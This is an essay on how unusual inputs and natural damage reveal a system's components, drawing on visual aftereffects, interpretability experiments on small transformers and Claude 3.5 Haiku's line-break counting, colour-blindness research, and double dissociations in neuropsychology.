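Vision researchers tested people with unusual inputs long before anyone tested language models this way. They can rarely put electrodes into a healthy person's brain, but they can ask someone to look at one pattern for a minute and then measure what has changed. Mollon (1977), in *The Feature Detector*, calls the reasoning behind such tests "the argument from after-effects". If the visual system contains detectors for some feature, long exposure to that feature should tire them selectively, so that the feature looks different or is harder to detect.

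Blakemore and Campbell published a well-known result of this kind in 1969, using gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. According to *On the hierarchical inheritance of aftereffects in the visual system* (Dickinson and Badcock, 2013), people who had looked at one grating became less sensitive to gratings of similar orientation, but not to those with much finer or coarser stripes. If a single mechanism handled all gratings, tiring it should have made all of them harder to see. The selective loss suggests separate channels, each tuned to a range of orientations and stripe widths. The loss occurs even when people move their eyes freely over the pattern, so an ordinary afterimage doesn't explain it.

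Channels also explain why a pattern can change its appearance. After someone stares at tilted lines, vertical lines seem to lean the other way. Imagine three channels that prefer lines at −10°, 0° and 10° from vertical, and suppose that a vertical line produces responses of 5, 10 and 5. If later stages take the average of the preferred angles, weighted by response, they get 0°. Now the person stares at lines tilted by 10°, which halves the response of the channel that prefers them and cuts its neighbour's by a fifth. A vertical line then produces 5, 8 and 2.5, and the average becomes

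(5 × (−10) + 8 × 0 + 2.5 × 10) / 15.5 ≈ −1.6°.

A line tilted by exactly 10° would not shift, because the channels on either side of it have lost equal amounts. The largest distortion affects patterns some way from the one that caused it, which Mollon calls the distance paradox. Apparent stripe width shows this paradox, with the greatest distortion for gratings whose stripes are between about 1.4 and 2 times as fine or as coarse as the adapting ones, but apparent contrast falls most for the adapting grating itself. Mollon infers that the stage that adapts represents stripe width by which of its neurons respond, and that it probably represents contrast in some other way.

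Electrode recordings have sometimes confirmed these inferences, at least in animals. In 1894 Sigmund Exner considered what happens when the two eyes see movement in opposite directions. The illusory movement people see afterwards depends on which eye is tested. He concluded that vision uses single cells sensitive to the direction of movement before the signals from the two eyes combine. Decades later, physiologists found direction-sensitive cells in the retinas of rabbits, pigeons and cats.

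Mollon himself states a weakness in the argument. An aftereffect is evidence only about the level of analysis at which adaptation occurs, and the aftereffect alone doesn't show which level that is. For example, staring at a curved grating can make a straight line look curved the other way, which might be due to adaptation in curvature detectors or in tilt channels. Blakemore and Over had people scan a grating of vertical curves. A vertical line looked curved after they had moved their eyes along the horizontal midline, but straight after they had moved them up and down. Curvature detectors should have adapted in both cases. Tilt channels predict both results, because each small region of the visual field was exposed to lines leaning only one way during horizontal scanning, but both ways during vertical scanning.

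Dickinson and Badcock make the same case about faces. After someone looks at a sad face, a neutral one tends to look happy, and other researchers had attributed such effects to stages that analyse faces. Dickinson and Badcock altered only the angle at the centre of the mouth. They then tested mouths without faces, turned on their side, and straight mouths that were tilted. The distortions in these simpler patterns were large enough to account for the change in expression, and depended on fine and coarse detail in the same way as that change did. On this view, the stages that analyse faces inherit the effect from early tilt channels. Those later stages may also adapt, but that isn't needed to explain the effect for these faces.

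One way to test for a later stage of visual processing is to rotate the test pattern. Early visual neurons are sharply tuned to orientation, so their adaptation should mostly affect patterns at the orientation that caused it, whereas adaptation in neurons that respond to an object at any angle should also affect rotated patterns. *Visual adaptation selective for individual limbs reveals hierarchical human body representation* applies this reasoning to the perceived length of forearms.

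When several stages adapt at once, an experimenter may attribute the wrong properties to a real part. Earlier studies had suggested that orientation channels are less selective for coarse stripes than for fine ones. Cass, Johnson and colleagues (2012) found the same in *Orientation-Specificity of Adaptation* when they assumed one kind of adaptation. They then allowed for a second kind that affects all orientations equally, and found that it was strongest for coarse stripes and occurred only in the eye that had seen the adapting pattern. With both kinds included, they found no evidence that the channels differed in selectivity; the coarse channels had seemed less selective because the two kinds of adaptation had been mixed together.

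### Bracket strings that fit two rules

Neural networks allow tighter control over what counts as unusual, because experimenters can choose all the training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit the training data, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The test used 1,000 new strings that had equal numbers of each bracket but broke the nesting rule, so only the counting rule accepts them.

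| String | In the training range? | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| ((() | yes | reject | reject | accept |
| )))( | yes | reject | reject | reject |
|)( | no | accept | reject | accept |
| ))(( | no | accept | reject | reject |

Every network classified at least 99% of the familiar strings correctly, but they differed on the new ones. Sixty-six accepted all the new strings, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, and only three of those rejected every one. The number of layers had the largest effect. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, those with two tended towards it, and those with three varied widely. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training examples, could also shift the share of new strings that a network rejected by 10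 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90.

Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their answers and saw clusters, which they take as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. This view fits the one-layer networks well, but it seems too simple for the three-layer ones, whose behaviour they describe as enormously varied.

One cluster of 18 networks followed neither rule. They accepted new strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They can't have relied on this rule during training, because it gets half of the bad training strings wrong. All 18 had one layer, and Li and colleagues had trained them without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights a network doesn't need. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a similar phase early in training. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that the rule is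 left over from that phase, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

The same behaviour could come from a part that no other part suppresses. Suppose a network gives each string the score

f − 10d,

where d is the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and f is 1 if the string begins with an opening bracket and −1 if it doesn't. It accepts a string if the score is positive. A good training string scores 1. A bad one has d of at least 2, because all the strings have even length, so it scores −19 or less. On the new strings d is zero and f alone decides. Here the first-symbol part is active on every string, but the count usually outweighs it. The new strings show that these networks respond to the first symbol. They don't show whether the response lies dormant in normal use.

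Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule from its internal activity on familiar strings alone. They looked at attention heads, components that collect information from different positions in the string and weight each position. In some networks, a head gave consistently different weights to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point and positions where they didn't. Among the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the new strings. However, about a third of all the networks that rejected more than half had no such head.

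They also checked whether a network's setup, meaning its number of layers and training settings, could identify nesting networks as well as its heads could. Each method had to rank a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other one, using networks held out of the analysis. Ranking by setup was right 95% of the time, and ranking by heads 85%. But for a combination of layers and weight decay that the analysis had never included, ranking by setup was right only 54% of the time, little better than guessing, while ranking by heads was right 73% of the time.

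To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the earlier positions. This made the nesting behaviour worse in networks with a head that picked out the violations in the new strings. But networks with what they call sign-matching heads, which pick out violations only when the string ends in one and the other brackets when it doesn't, became *better* at rejecting the new strings. So a head can be a reliable sign that a network follows the nesting rule and still interfere with that behaviour.

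The striking contrast between the two types of head appears when heads are classified by their behaviour on the new strings. If they are classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening attention tends to weaken nesting for both types. The two classifications group the heads differently because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to picking out violations when the strings became unfamiliar.

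Flattening attention also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%, but it often had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, which may be partly because the effects on familiar strings varied so little. Whatever the correlation, a component can look dispensable on familiar inputs, perhaps because others compensate for its loss, and still matter a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

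A second experiment, on 79 networks that turn English statements into questions, gave a milder result. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network might move the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't", or the main one, "does". A head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences again helped to predict which one a network would move, but ablating that head changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues conclude that one can predict what a network will do from patterns that don't cause it, an aim they call instrumentalist, much as Dennett might. A component that successfully predicts behaviour on new inputs may therefore be a by-product of the mechanism rather than a part of it.

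### Misleading a model about the length of a line

In the bracket experiments, the unusual inputs separated two rules the experimenters had chosen in advance. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, started from a mechanism and used it to design an unusual input. They studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives text as tokens, numbered chunks that are often whole words, and the input doesn't give the length of a token or a line. Yet by the third line of a passage, the model usually breaks lines in the right places.

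According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model keeps a running count of the characters in the current line, compares it with the width of earlier lines, and then checks whether the next word will fit. They first found ten features that represent the count, each active over a different range, such as 35 to 55 characters. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form one continuous, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. Certain attention heads in effect rotate this curve so that a count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes these heads respond most strongly near the end of the line.

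Interventions supported this account. Removing the six dimensions noticeably worsened the model's predictions only where the next token should have been a line break. Replacing the model's representation of the count with the average representation of a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break back to the previous one. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, they attended to the marker "@@" instead. That makes sense in a diff, where one may want to start counting from the marker. This observation led to the unusual test input. If these heads also measure lines in ordinary prose, putting "@@" into a sentence should disturb the model's estimate of the line's length, even though the line's length has not changed.

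One test used a passage wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line had reached 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the line had to break. Without the marker, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. When "@@" was inserted, the model no longer predicted the break reliably, and the attention heads attended to the marker as well as to the previous line break.

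Any stray symbols might confuse a model, so Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same positions. Half repeated a single character, as "@@" does, but repetition made no clear difference. Most sequences had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction severely, and the seven they list, including ">>", "||" and "@@", mostly look like code or separators. Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

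These controls make the failure much more informative, since most arbitrary insertions don't produce it. They leave open one alternative explanation, which is that symbols typical of code might lead the model to stop treating the text as wrapped prose. That could both attract the heads and lower the probability of a line break. A further test counts against this as the whole explanation. When the model was asked directly which of two lines was shorter, "@@" caused errors there too, whichever order the choices came in. The size of the error depended on the text after the marker. If that text was longer than the other line, the model correctly chose the other line as shorter. This result fits the model having begun its count at the marker, and is harder to explain as general confusion about the type of text.

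The experiment is evidence for a part that estimates length and takes its starting point from certain heads. It is weaker evidence for the exact boundaries of that part, because Gurnee and colleagues can describe the count as ten features or as one curve, and "@@" should mislead the model on either description.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

How a system learns something new may also reveal its parts. Evans required a belief to serve many projects, and a similar standard makes sense for a world model, an internal representation of the situation that produces the data. If a network predicts the moves in a board game by keeping track of the board, it should easily learn other facts about the board, while a network that predicts moves in some other way may not.

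Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test. They train an already trained network a little more on a small invented task, then look at how it extrapolates to other cases. In the board game Othello, for example, they assign each position a random label, 0 or 1, and give the network 100 examples. Because the labels are random, new positions have no correct answer. But different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that represents the board should give those sequences the same label. Over many such tasks, it should also tend to give different boards different labels. They score each tendency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

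Their transformer's top choice of move was legal more than 99% of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained transformer. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one. After training on games, four other types of network got better at treating identical boards alike, but all got worse at telling different boards apart.

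The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same set of next moves. The researchers also trained some networks to output the entire board, and these often got squares wrong while getting the legal moves right. This suggests that the networks keep track of enough of the board to choose a legal move, but not all of it.

When Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to predict which player had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one with no earlier training on games. Training on games had taught it something useful about boards, though less than a full board. The low scores are evidence against a representation that the network applies readily and completely to any new question, which is a demanding standard.

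Their most discussed experiment was about planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses and falls with the square of the distance. Both accounts predict where a planet will go next. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the remaining points badly.

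To see what the transformer was doing instead, the researchers trained it on forces in many more solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Five different samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so distance made no difference. The same search found the correct law every time when it was applied to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search can therefore find Newton's law, so the formulas fit the data poorly because of the transformer.

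In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point to the way positions were encoded as a cause of this result, so it need not mean that transformers learn rules of thumb and never physics. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had only partly learned which bins were close together, and that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. A network that represents distances poorly is unlikely to work out a force from them.

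Liu and colleagues then trained small networks on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and some noise to keep errors from building up. The result depended on how many past positions a network received. When a network received only the two latest positions, a linear probe of its activations accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force, compared with about 90% when it received 100 positions. For the dimensions and direction of the ellipse, the probe accounted for 99.8% of the variation with 100 positions and about 90% with two. Liu and colleagues call the two-position network Newtonian and the 100-position network Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately.

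These labels are stronger than the evidence for them, since probes can decode both sets of quantities fairly well in each network. A planet's position and velocity determine both its force and its ellipse, so a network that uses one may also contain information about the other. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would predict better in situations far from its training data, but they didn't test this. One could do so by moving a planet onto a new orbit halfway through the record. A network that fits a single ellipse to the whole record so far should predict badly for a while, whereas one that works from the latest positions should recover almost at once.

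The test by Vafa and colleagues has limits, which they partly acknowledge. The researcher must propose a world model first, so a failure doesn't show what the network uses instead. The test also retrains the network, so it measures how easily a little training can put a representation to new use. A network might track something for its usual task in a form that such training fails to exploit.

### Parts that are idle in normal use

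One objection to all these experiments is that an unusual input may trigger machinery that ordinary inputs don't. Suppose the teapot plate has a cut-out that protects it from frost. An ice pack would trip the cut-out, and the plate's response would be no evidence about how it holds 80 degrees in a kitchen. The objection has some experimental support. A quarter of Li's sign-matching heads changed what they attended to on new strings, even though those strings differed only slightly from the usual ones, with the same two symbols and the same range of lengths.

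Moving away from the usual range in small steps helps show whether a separate mechanism is producing the unusual behaviour. With x₂ fixed at 3, raising x₁ from 8 to 12 in steps of 1 makes System 1 give 11, 12, 13, 13 and 13, while System 2 gives 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. The first sequence levels off where System 1's definition predicts. If a system behaved normally up to some value far outside the range and then did something new, a separate mechanism would be the more likely explanation. Small steps are not always possible, however. For example, a string of brackets either has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or it doesn't, so there are no intermediate cases to test.

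Another safeguard is to watch the same components on both ordinary and unusual inputs, because a behavioural failure alone shows only that some part of the system can produce it. Gurnee and colleagues had seen the counting heads at work on ordinary lines before they used "@@" to disrupt them. The "@@" acts through heads that the model uses for prose and disturbs the estimate that those heads help to make, even if it also triggers a way of reading code that plays no role in prose.

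Craver's criteria also require a part to exist under the conditions that the explanation is about. A mechanism that operates only on unusual inputs is as real as any other, but it doesn't explain normal behaviour. Which mechanism matters depends on what one wants to know. The counting rule explains how Li's 18 first-symbol networks could do so well in training, but someone who wants to predict how one of them will handle a badly ordered string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets needs to know how it responds to the first symbol.

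## Natural losses: colour blindness and brain injury

You can tell the two linear sound boxes apart by cutting a wire, but not by choosing different sounds to play. Scientists can't deliberately damage people to run the same test, but inheritance and injury sometimes have a similar effect. This kind of evidence has worked best for colour vision. By studying people born without one of its three components, scientists worked out what each component responds to long before anyone could examine one directly.

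### Three variables, but which three?

A person with normal colour vision can match any test light with a mixture of three fixed "primary" lights, such as a red, a green and a blue one. Sometimes the person has to add one primary to the test light instead, which counts as a negative amount. Three numbers, the amounts of the primaries, therefore describe any light for colour matching.

There are three numbers because the retina has three types of cone, the cells that provide colour vision in good light. They are called L, M and S because they are most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. A cone's response depends only on how much light it absorbs. Two lights therefore look the same if each type of cone absorbs as much from one as from the other, even if their wavelengths differ.

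Colour matches alone don't reveal how sensitive each type of cone is to each wavelength. A 3 × 3 matrix converts the amounts of the primaries into responses of the L, M and S cones, but any other invertible matrix predicts the same matches, for the same algebraic reason as with the sound boxes. According to Stockman and Sharpe (2000), in *The spectral sensitivities of the middle- and long-wavelength-sensitive cones derived from measurements*, five of the matrix's nine entries have to come from other evidence. Of the remaining four, one is zero because S cones don't respond to the red primary, and three only set the units.

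### What colour-blind people confuse

Protanopes lack working L cones and deuteranopes lack working M cones. Each condition affects about one man in a hundred, according to *Standard Response Functions for Protanopic and Deuteranopic Vision* (Judd, 1944). Both groups normally accept the colour matches other people make, but they confuse many lights that other people can tell apart.

These extra confusions reveal the missing component. Suppose two lights produce cone responses (L, M, S) of (6, 4, 2) and (9, 4, 2). They differ only in L, so a protanope can't tell them apart. A scientist who doesn't yet know the cones' sensitivities can measure only mixtures of the three responses, say

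P = L + M, Q = L − M, R = M + S.

In these terms the lights are (10, 2, 6) and (13, 5, 6), which differ by (3, 3, 0). A protanope also confuses lights with cone responses (1, 5, 3) and (3, 5, 3). These become (6, −4, 8) and (8, −2, 8), which differ by (2, 2, 0). Any two lights that a protanope confuses differ along the direction (1, 1, 0), which is how a change in L alone appears in the scientist's variables.

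A deuteranope's confusions similarly lie along (1, −1, 1). Apart from scale, the only combination of the three variables that stays constant along both directions is 2R − P + Q, which equals 2S. The two groups together therefore reveal the S component. Separating L and M completely in this way also requires tritanopes, who lack working S cones and are much rarer.

Colour diagrams usually plot only the proportions of the three variables and leave out brightness. On such a diagram, the colours that a person missing one component confuses lie on straight lines that all meet at one point. This point represents an imaginary light that would affect only the missing component. James Clerk Maxwell explained this in a letter of 1855, which Judd quotes. Maxwell inferred that colour-blind people lack one of three sensations, which might depend on "some undiscovered structure or organic arrangement".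 When Judd plotted measurements published in 1935, the protanopes' lines all passed very close to one point, and most of the deuteranopes' lines passed fairly close to another.

Judd's own calculation had nine constants to fix. The two meeting points fixed four, three more set the units, and he chose the last two to give simple curves with one peak each. In 1886 Arthur König had used this freedom differently, by making one component correspond to a blue that looks neither reddish nor greenish. König later gave this up, and how a colour looks turned out to be a poor guide to the components.

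### Why the inference worked

The inference relies on the König hypothesis, which says that a dichromat, a person with only two working components, has two of the three found in normal vision. Dichromats accept the colour matches that people with normal vision make, which partly supports the hypothesis. If a protanope's M cones contained an unusual pigment, lights that match for other people would usually affect those cones differently, and he would reject some normal matches.

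However, accepting normal matches doesn't show that a component is missing. In 1897 Fick suggested that deuteranopes have all three pigments but that some of the nerve signals are fused. If the fused signal were L + M, deuteranopes would still accept every normal match, because lights with equal L, M and S also have equal L + M. Their confusions would again lie along one direction, but L would rise as M fell, and interpreting that direction as a missing component would be a mistake. In 1965 William Rushton ruled this out by showing that the M pigment is missing from the central retina of deuteranopes. Dichromats seem to have as many cones as other people, so they lack a pigment rather than a set of cells.

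Stockman and Sharpe used genetics to check the hypothesis. Because some of the dichromats in earlier studies may have carried hybrid genes that produce abnormal pigments, they chose nine protanopes and 20 deuteranopes whose genes produce normal ones. These observers saw a test light alternate with a reference light 25 times a second, and adjusted the test light until the flicker vanished or was as faint as possible. The speed of the flicker and a violet background kept the S cones from contributing. Each observer then had only one type of cone to rely on, so the settings measured that type's sensitivity directly.

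Stockman and Sharpe then looked for the weighted sum of normal observers' matching data that best fitted these measurements, allowing for differences in how much light the lens and central retina filter out. For the protanopes, the typical error was 0.021 log units, or about 5%. Stockman and Sharpe warn that curve fitting can hide real differences between groups. But the dichromats' results agreed well with earlier measurements, mostly on people with normal vision, that had used changing coloured backgrounds to isolate one cone type at a time.

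Evidence from single cells supports the same conclusion. *The two subsystems of colour vision* compares sensitivities derived by König's method with Schnapf and Baylor's electrical recordings from single receptors, and the two agree closely. Stockman, in *Colour matching functions (and individual differences)*, places the sensitivity peaks at 441, 541 and 566 nanometres, values that are now part of an international standard.

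The genetic work also showed that normal components differ slightly between people. The L pigment has two common versions, with peaks about 2.7 nanometres apart. In a sample of 304 white men, 56% carried one version and 44% carried the other.

### One patient, two tasks

Inheriting a gene that leaves out one pigment has little effect on the others, but a stroke or head wound may damage several components at once, each only partly. Nobody has a simple equation that links those components to what the patient can do. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who use the effects of brain injury to study the normal mind, still reason in a similar way. They look for dissociations, in which damage impairs one task and spares another.

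*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two cases. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat six digits in order. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, because HM could have lost something needed only for the later stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington studied KF, who had suffered a severe head injury. When KF heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned pairs of words normally. Warrington's colleague Tim Shallice at first told her this was "theoretically impossible".

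KF's case was informative because the leading theory ruled it out. A single dissociation is usually weaker evidence, because one task may be harder than the other. Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This is no reason to think that the brain has a separate system for each, since a single damaged reading system may fail on harder words first. Neuropsychologists call such a pattern a resource artefact. Karl Lashley had found a similar difference in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed their running of a complex maze, but destroying as much as half did not affect a simpler maze habit.

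In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber applied the objection to brain damage that impairs discrimination by sight but not by touch. Sight might just be more vulnerable to that damage. He wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who failed at touch but succeeded at sight, because then the first patient's problem could not be explained just by sight being harder. Teuber called this combination a double dissociation.

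Shallice showed in 1988 that two patients can still mislead. Suppose both tasks rely on one system, and scores depend on how much of it survives:

| Share of the system left | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 95 | 70 |
| 30% | 10 | 30 |

Damage to a single system can produce what looks like a double dissociation. This can happen when performance on task A holds up under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task B declines steadily. A patient with 70% of the system left then does better on task A than on task B, and a patient with 30% left does better on task B than on task A. Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other on each task. One patient should do better than the other on task A and worse on task B. A single system can't produce this crossover if having more of it never makes performance on either task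 worse, because the less damaged patient will do at least as well on both.

### Two ways to read a word

English spelling gives neuropsychologists a convenient pair of tasks. A reader could look up a whole word in a mental dictionary, or could work out its sound from rules about letters. A dictionary has no entry for an invented word such as "slint". The rules can handle "slint", but they make "pint" rhyme with "mint". The dual-route model holds that skilled readers have both, and it predicts what happens when one is damaged:

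| Damaged route | "mint" (regular) | "pint" (irregular) | "slint" (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | correct | rhymes with "mint" | correct |
| Rules | correct | correct | wrong or no answer |

In surface dyslexia, patients read regular and invented words well but pronounce many irregular words as if they were regular. In phonological dyslexia, they read familiar words well, including irregular ones, but have trouble with invented words. According to Davies, nobody has found a patient who has completely lost one kind of reading and kept the other perfectly intact. Max Coltheart, who developed the dual-route model, replies that the model doesn't predict such patients, because it doesn't specify where the routes are in the brain or whether an injury could destroy one without damaging the other.

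To draw conclusions about normal reading from these patients, one needs further assumptions. Alfonso Caramazza set out the main ones in 1986, and Davies describes them as follows:

- Modularity: the normal mind is made up of somewhat independent components.
- Transparency, which Coltheart calls subtractivity: damage can remove or impair components and connections but doesn't add new ones, and the undamaged components go on working as before, as far as the damage allows.
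- Universality: everyone without brain damage has the same components connected in the same way, although they may work better in some people than in others.

Caramazza also objected to averaging the scores of patients with the same diagnosis, because their injuries may have damaged different components. That is one reason neuropsychologists often study single patients.

Transparency extends the König hypothesis to the whole mind, but no gene test can confirm that a patient's remaining components are normal. Patients may also learn new ways to do a task. If these new ways use existing components, they don't violate transparency, but they make the patients' scores harder to interpret.

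The tasks themselves also seemed to support the dual-route model, because it was hard to see how one mechanism could pronounce both an irregular word like "pint" and an invented one like "slint". In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland trained a single neural network on 2,897 one-syllable words. It pronounced more than 97% of them correctly, including irregular ones, but was poor at invented words. A later network by David Plaut and colleagues pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly and read invented words about as well as healthy adults.

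To explain the patients, these researchers added a second route that goes from spelling to meaning and then to sound. If this route helps with irregular words during learning, the direct route may never master all of them. When the route through meaning is damaged, the patient misreads the words that the direct route never mastered, for example by making "pint" rhyme with "mint". Their explanation of the two kinds of dyslexia also has two routes, but the direct one helps to read irregular words as well as invented ones.

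Some patients with damaged knowledge of word meanings still read irregular words normally. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the direct routes of these patients had learned more irregular words before the injury. Coltheart calls this explanation circular. It may be true, but there is usually no test from before the injury to check it against. If healthy readers rely on the direct route to different degrees, the same injury will affect them differently, and comparing two patients becomes much less informative.

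### Double dissociations without specialised parts

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) asks what researchers could learn if they kept studying new patients indefinitely. He treats a theory as a diagram in which inputs lead through components to outputs. He assumes that injuries only delete parts of the diagram, that each ability needs all its normal paths, and that every possible injury eventually occurs.

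Someone who can say or write a word after either hearing or seeing it has four abilities. Suppose all four depend on one central component. A patient who can say a word he hears and write a word he sees must have all the connections intact, so he must have the other two abilities as well. A patient who has lost exactly one of the four therefore refutes this design. On Glymour's assumptions, evidence from patients can distinguish many diagrams of how components are connected, but not those that differ only by redundant components. The inference depends on which combinations of abilities occur, not on whether any two patients form a double dissociation.

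This changes if damage can be partial. A weakened central component may fail only at the most demanding of the four abilities, so a patient who has lost just one ability no longer refutes the design. Two components can even produce a double dissociation when both tasks use both of them, if task A demands more of one component and task B demands more of the other. The patients' scores can then cross over as Shallice required. The two components are distinct, but assigning one to each task would be wrong. Glymour concludes that researchers need independent evidence about how much each ability demands of each component.

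Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that a single process can produce a double dissociation. This could happen, for example, if the process helps one task and harms the other. When people have to decide whether strings of letters are real words, being more cautious about answering "word" makes them reject more invented words but also more real ones. A patient who is too cautious and another who is not cautious enough would show a double dissociation with a crossover, although they differ only in how cautious they are.

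To rule this out, Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a reversed association, in which performance on the two tasks rises or falls together in one comparison but moves in opposite directions in another. A single process can't produce this if performance on each task always improves, or always gets worse, as the process becomes more efficient. Kadlec and van Rooij agree in *Beyond Existence*, written for the same journal discussion as Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), but they show that the two processes need not be independent. In a slightly altered version of their example, a single quantity, p, controls both processes, so that one has efficiency p and the other has efficiency 1 − p². Performance on task A is the sum of the two, 1 + p − p², and performance on task B is p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, performance on both tasks improves. As p rises from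 0.5 to 1, performance on task B continues to improve, but performance on task A falls from 1.25 back to 1.

*How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives a more familiar example. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. This double dissociation shows that some chemical processes must differ between the two foods, but it doesn't show that the body digests them with separate systems. The difference is small, and most of the system is shared.

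In another of Chater's examples, two tasks normally use exactly the same parts. People usually stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write properly. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The tasks dissociate only because people can compensate for each injury in one task but not the other.

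Shallice himself gave a case with no boundary between components. One patient may be blind at a spot 9 degrees from the centre of vision and see normally at 15 degrees, while another has the reverse problem. Different cells handle the two spots, but they do the same job at different points in a continuous field.

Chater thinks brain injuries can help decide between theories. Even one dissociation is strong evidence against a whole class of models if none of them can reproduce it, and he mentions phonological dyslexia as a difficulty for some neural networks.

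### An inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts that double dissociations can have these other causes, but he denies that this undermines neuropsychology. He argues that its critics are attacking a rule of inference that researchers seldom claimed to use. No science can deduce an explanation from its data, and nobody dismisses reaction times for that reason. A double dissociation supports the existence of separate components if they explain it better than the available alternatives do. Neural networks make this comparison more demanding by supplying better alternatives.

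He illustrates the argument with an imaginary brain that has two locations. Either a single route handles both tasks and is spread over the whole brain, or there are two routes, which are equally likely to occupy separate locations or to both be spread over the whole brain. Suppose a pair of patients has a 0.001 chance of showing a double dissociation if there is one route or two spread-out routes. If the two routes are in separate locations, the chance is 0.1 for patients with damage in different places and zero for patients with damage in the same place.

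If nobody knows where the damage is, the chance for separately located routes averages 0.05. The overall chance with two routes is then (0.001 + 0.05)/2 = 0.0255, which is 25.5 times the chance with one route. If scans show that the damage is in different places, the overall chance rises to (0.001 + 0.1)/2 = 0.0505, which is 50.5 times the chance with one route. This extra support depends on the routes being in the same places in both patients. If each route were equally likely to be in either location in the second patient, the scans would add nothing.

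Davies chose these numbers only as an illustration. They show why a double dissociation can be good evidence without being proof, and why other evidence may outweigh it. If one route had seemed 100 times as likely as two beforehand, a ratio of 25.5 would raise the probability of two routes to only about 20%. Evidence for two routes over one also doesn't show what those routes are. Both accounts of reading have two routes, so the existence of both kinds of dyslexia can't show which account is right.

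The calculation also depends on how researchers found the patients. Plunkett and Bandelow trained a network with a single route to produce plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies by randomly removing 1% of its connections. By a strict standard, 126 copies kept the regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse. Davies estimates that two copies chosen at random would show a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. But anyone who searched all the copies would find 126 such pairs, because the one reverse copy forms a pair with each of the others. Neuropsychologists see far fewer patients than this, but they often choose to report the most striking ones. The chance for a random pair can therefore greatly understate how easily a single route could produce the published cases.

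### When is a difference a dissociation?

By the usual definition, a patient shows a dissociation if one score is below the normal range and another is within it. The two scores may be almost equal, with one just below the cut-off and the other just above. Suppose a patient's true ability on both tasks is exactly at the cut-off, and chance errors on the two tests are independent. Half the time, the scores will fall on opposite sides of the cut-off and the patient will seem to show a dissociation.

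*Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) reports simulations in which the usual criteria produced very high rates of false dissociations in patients whose deficits were the same on both tasks. The rates became acceptable when the criteria also required the gap between a patient's two scores to be unusual compared with the gaps in healthy people. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that an unusual gap is the only logically necessary condition.

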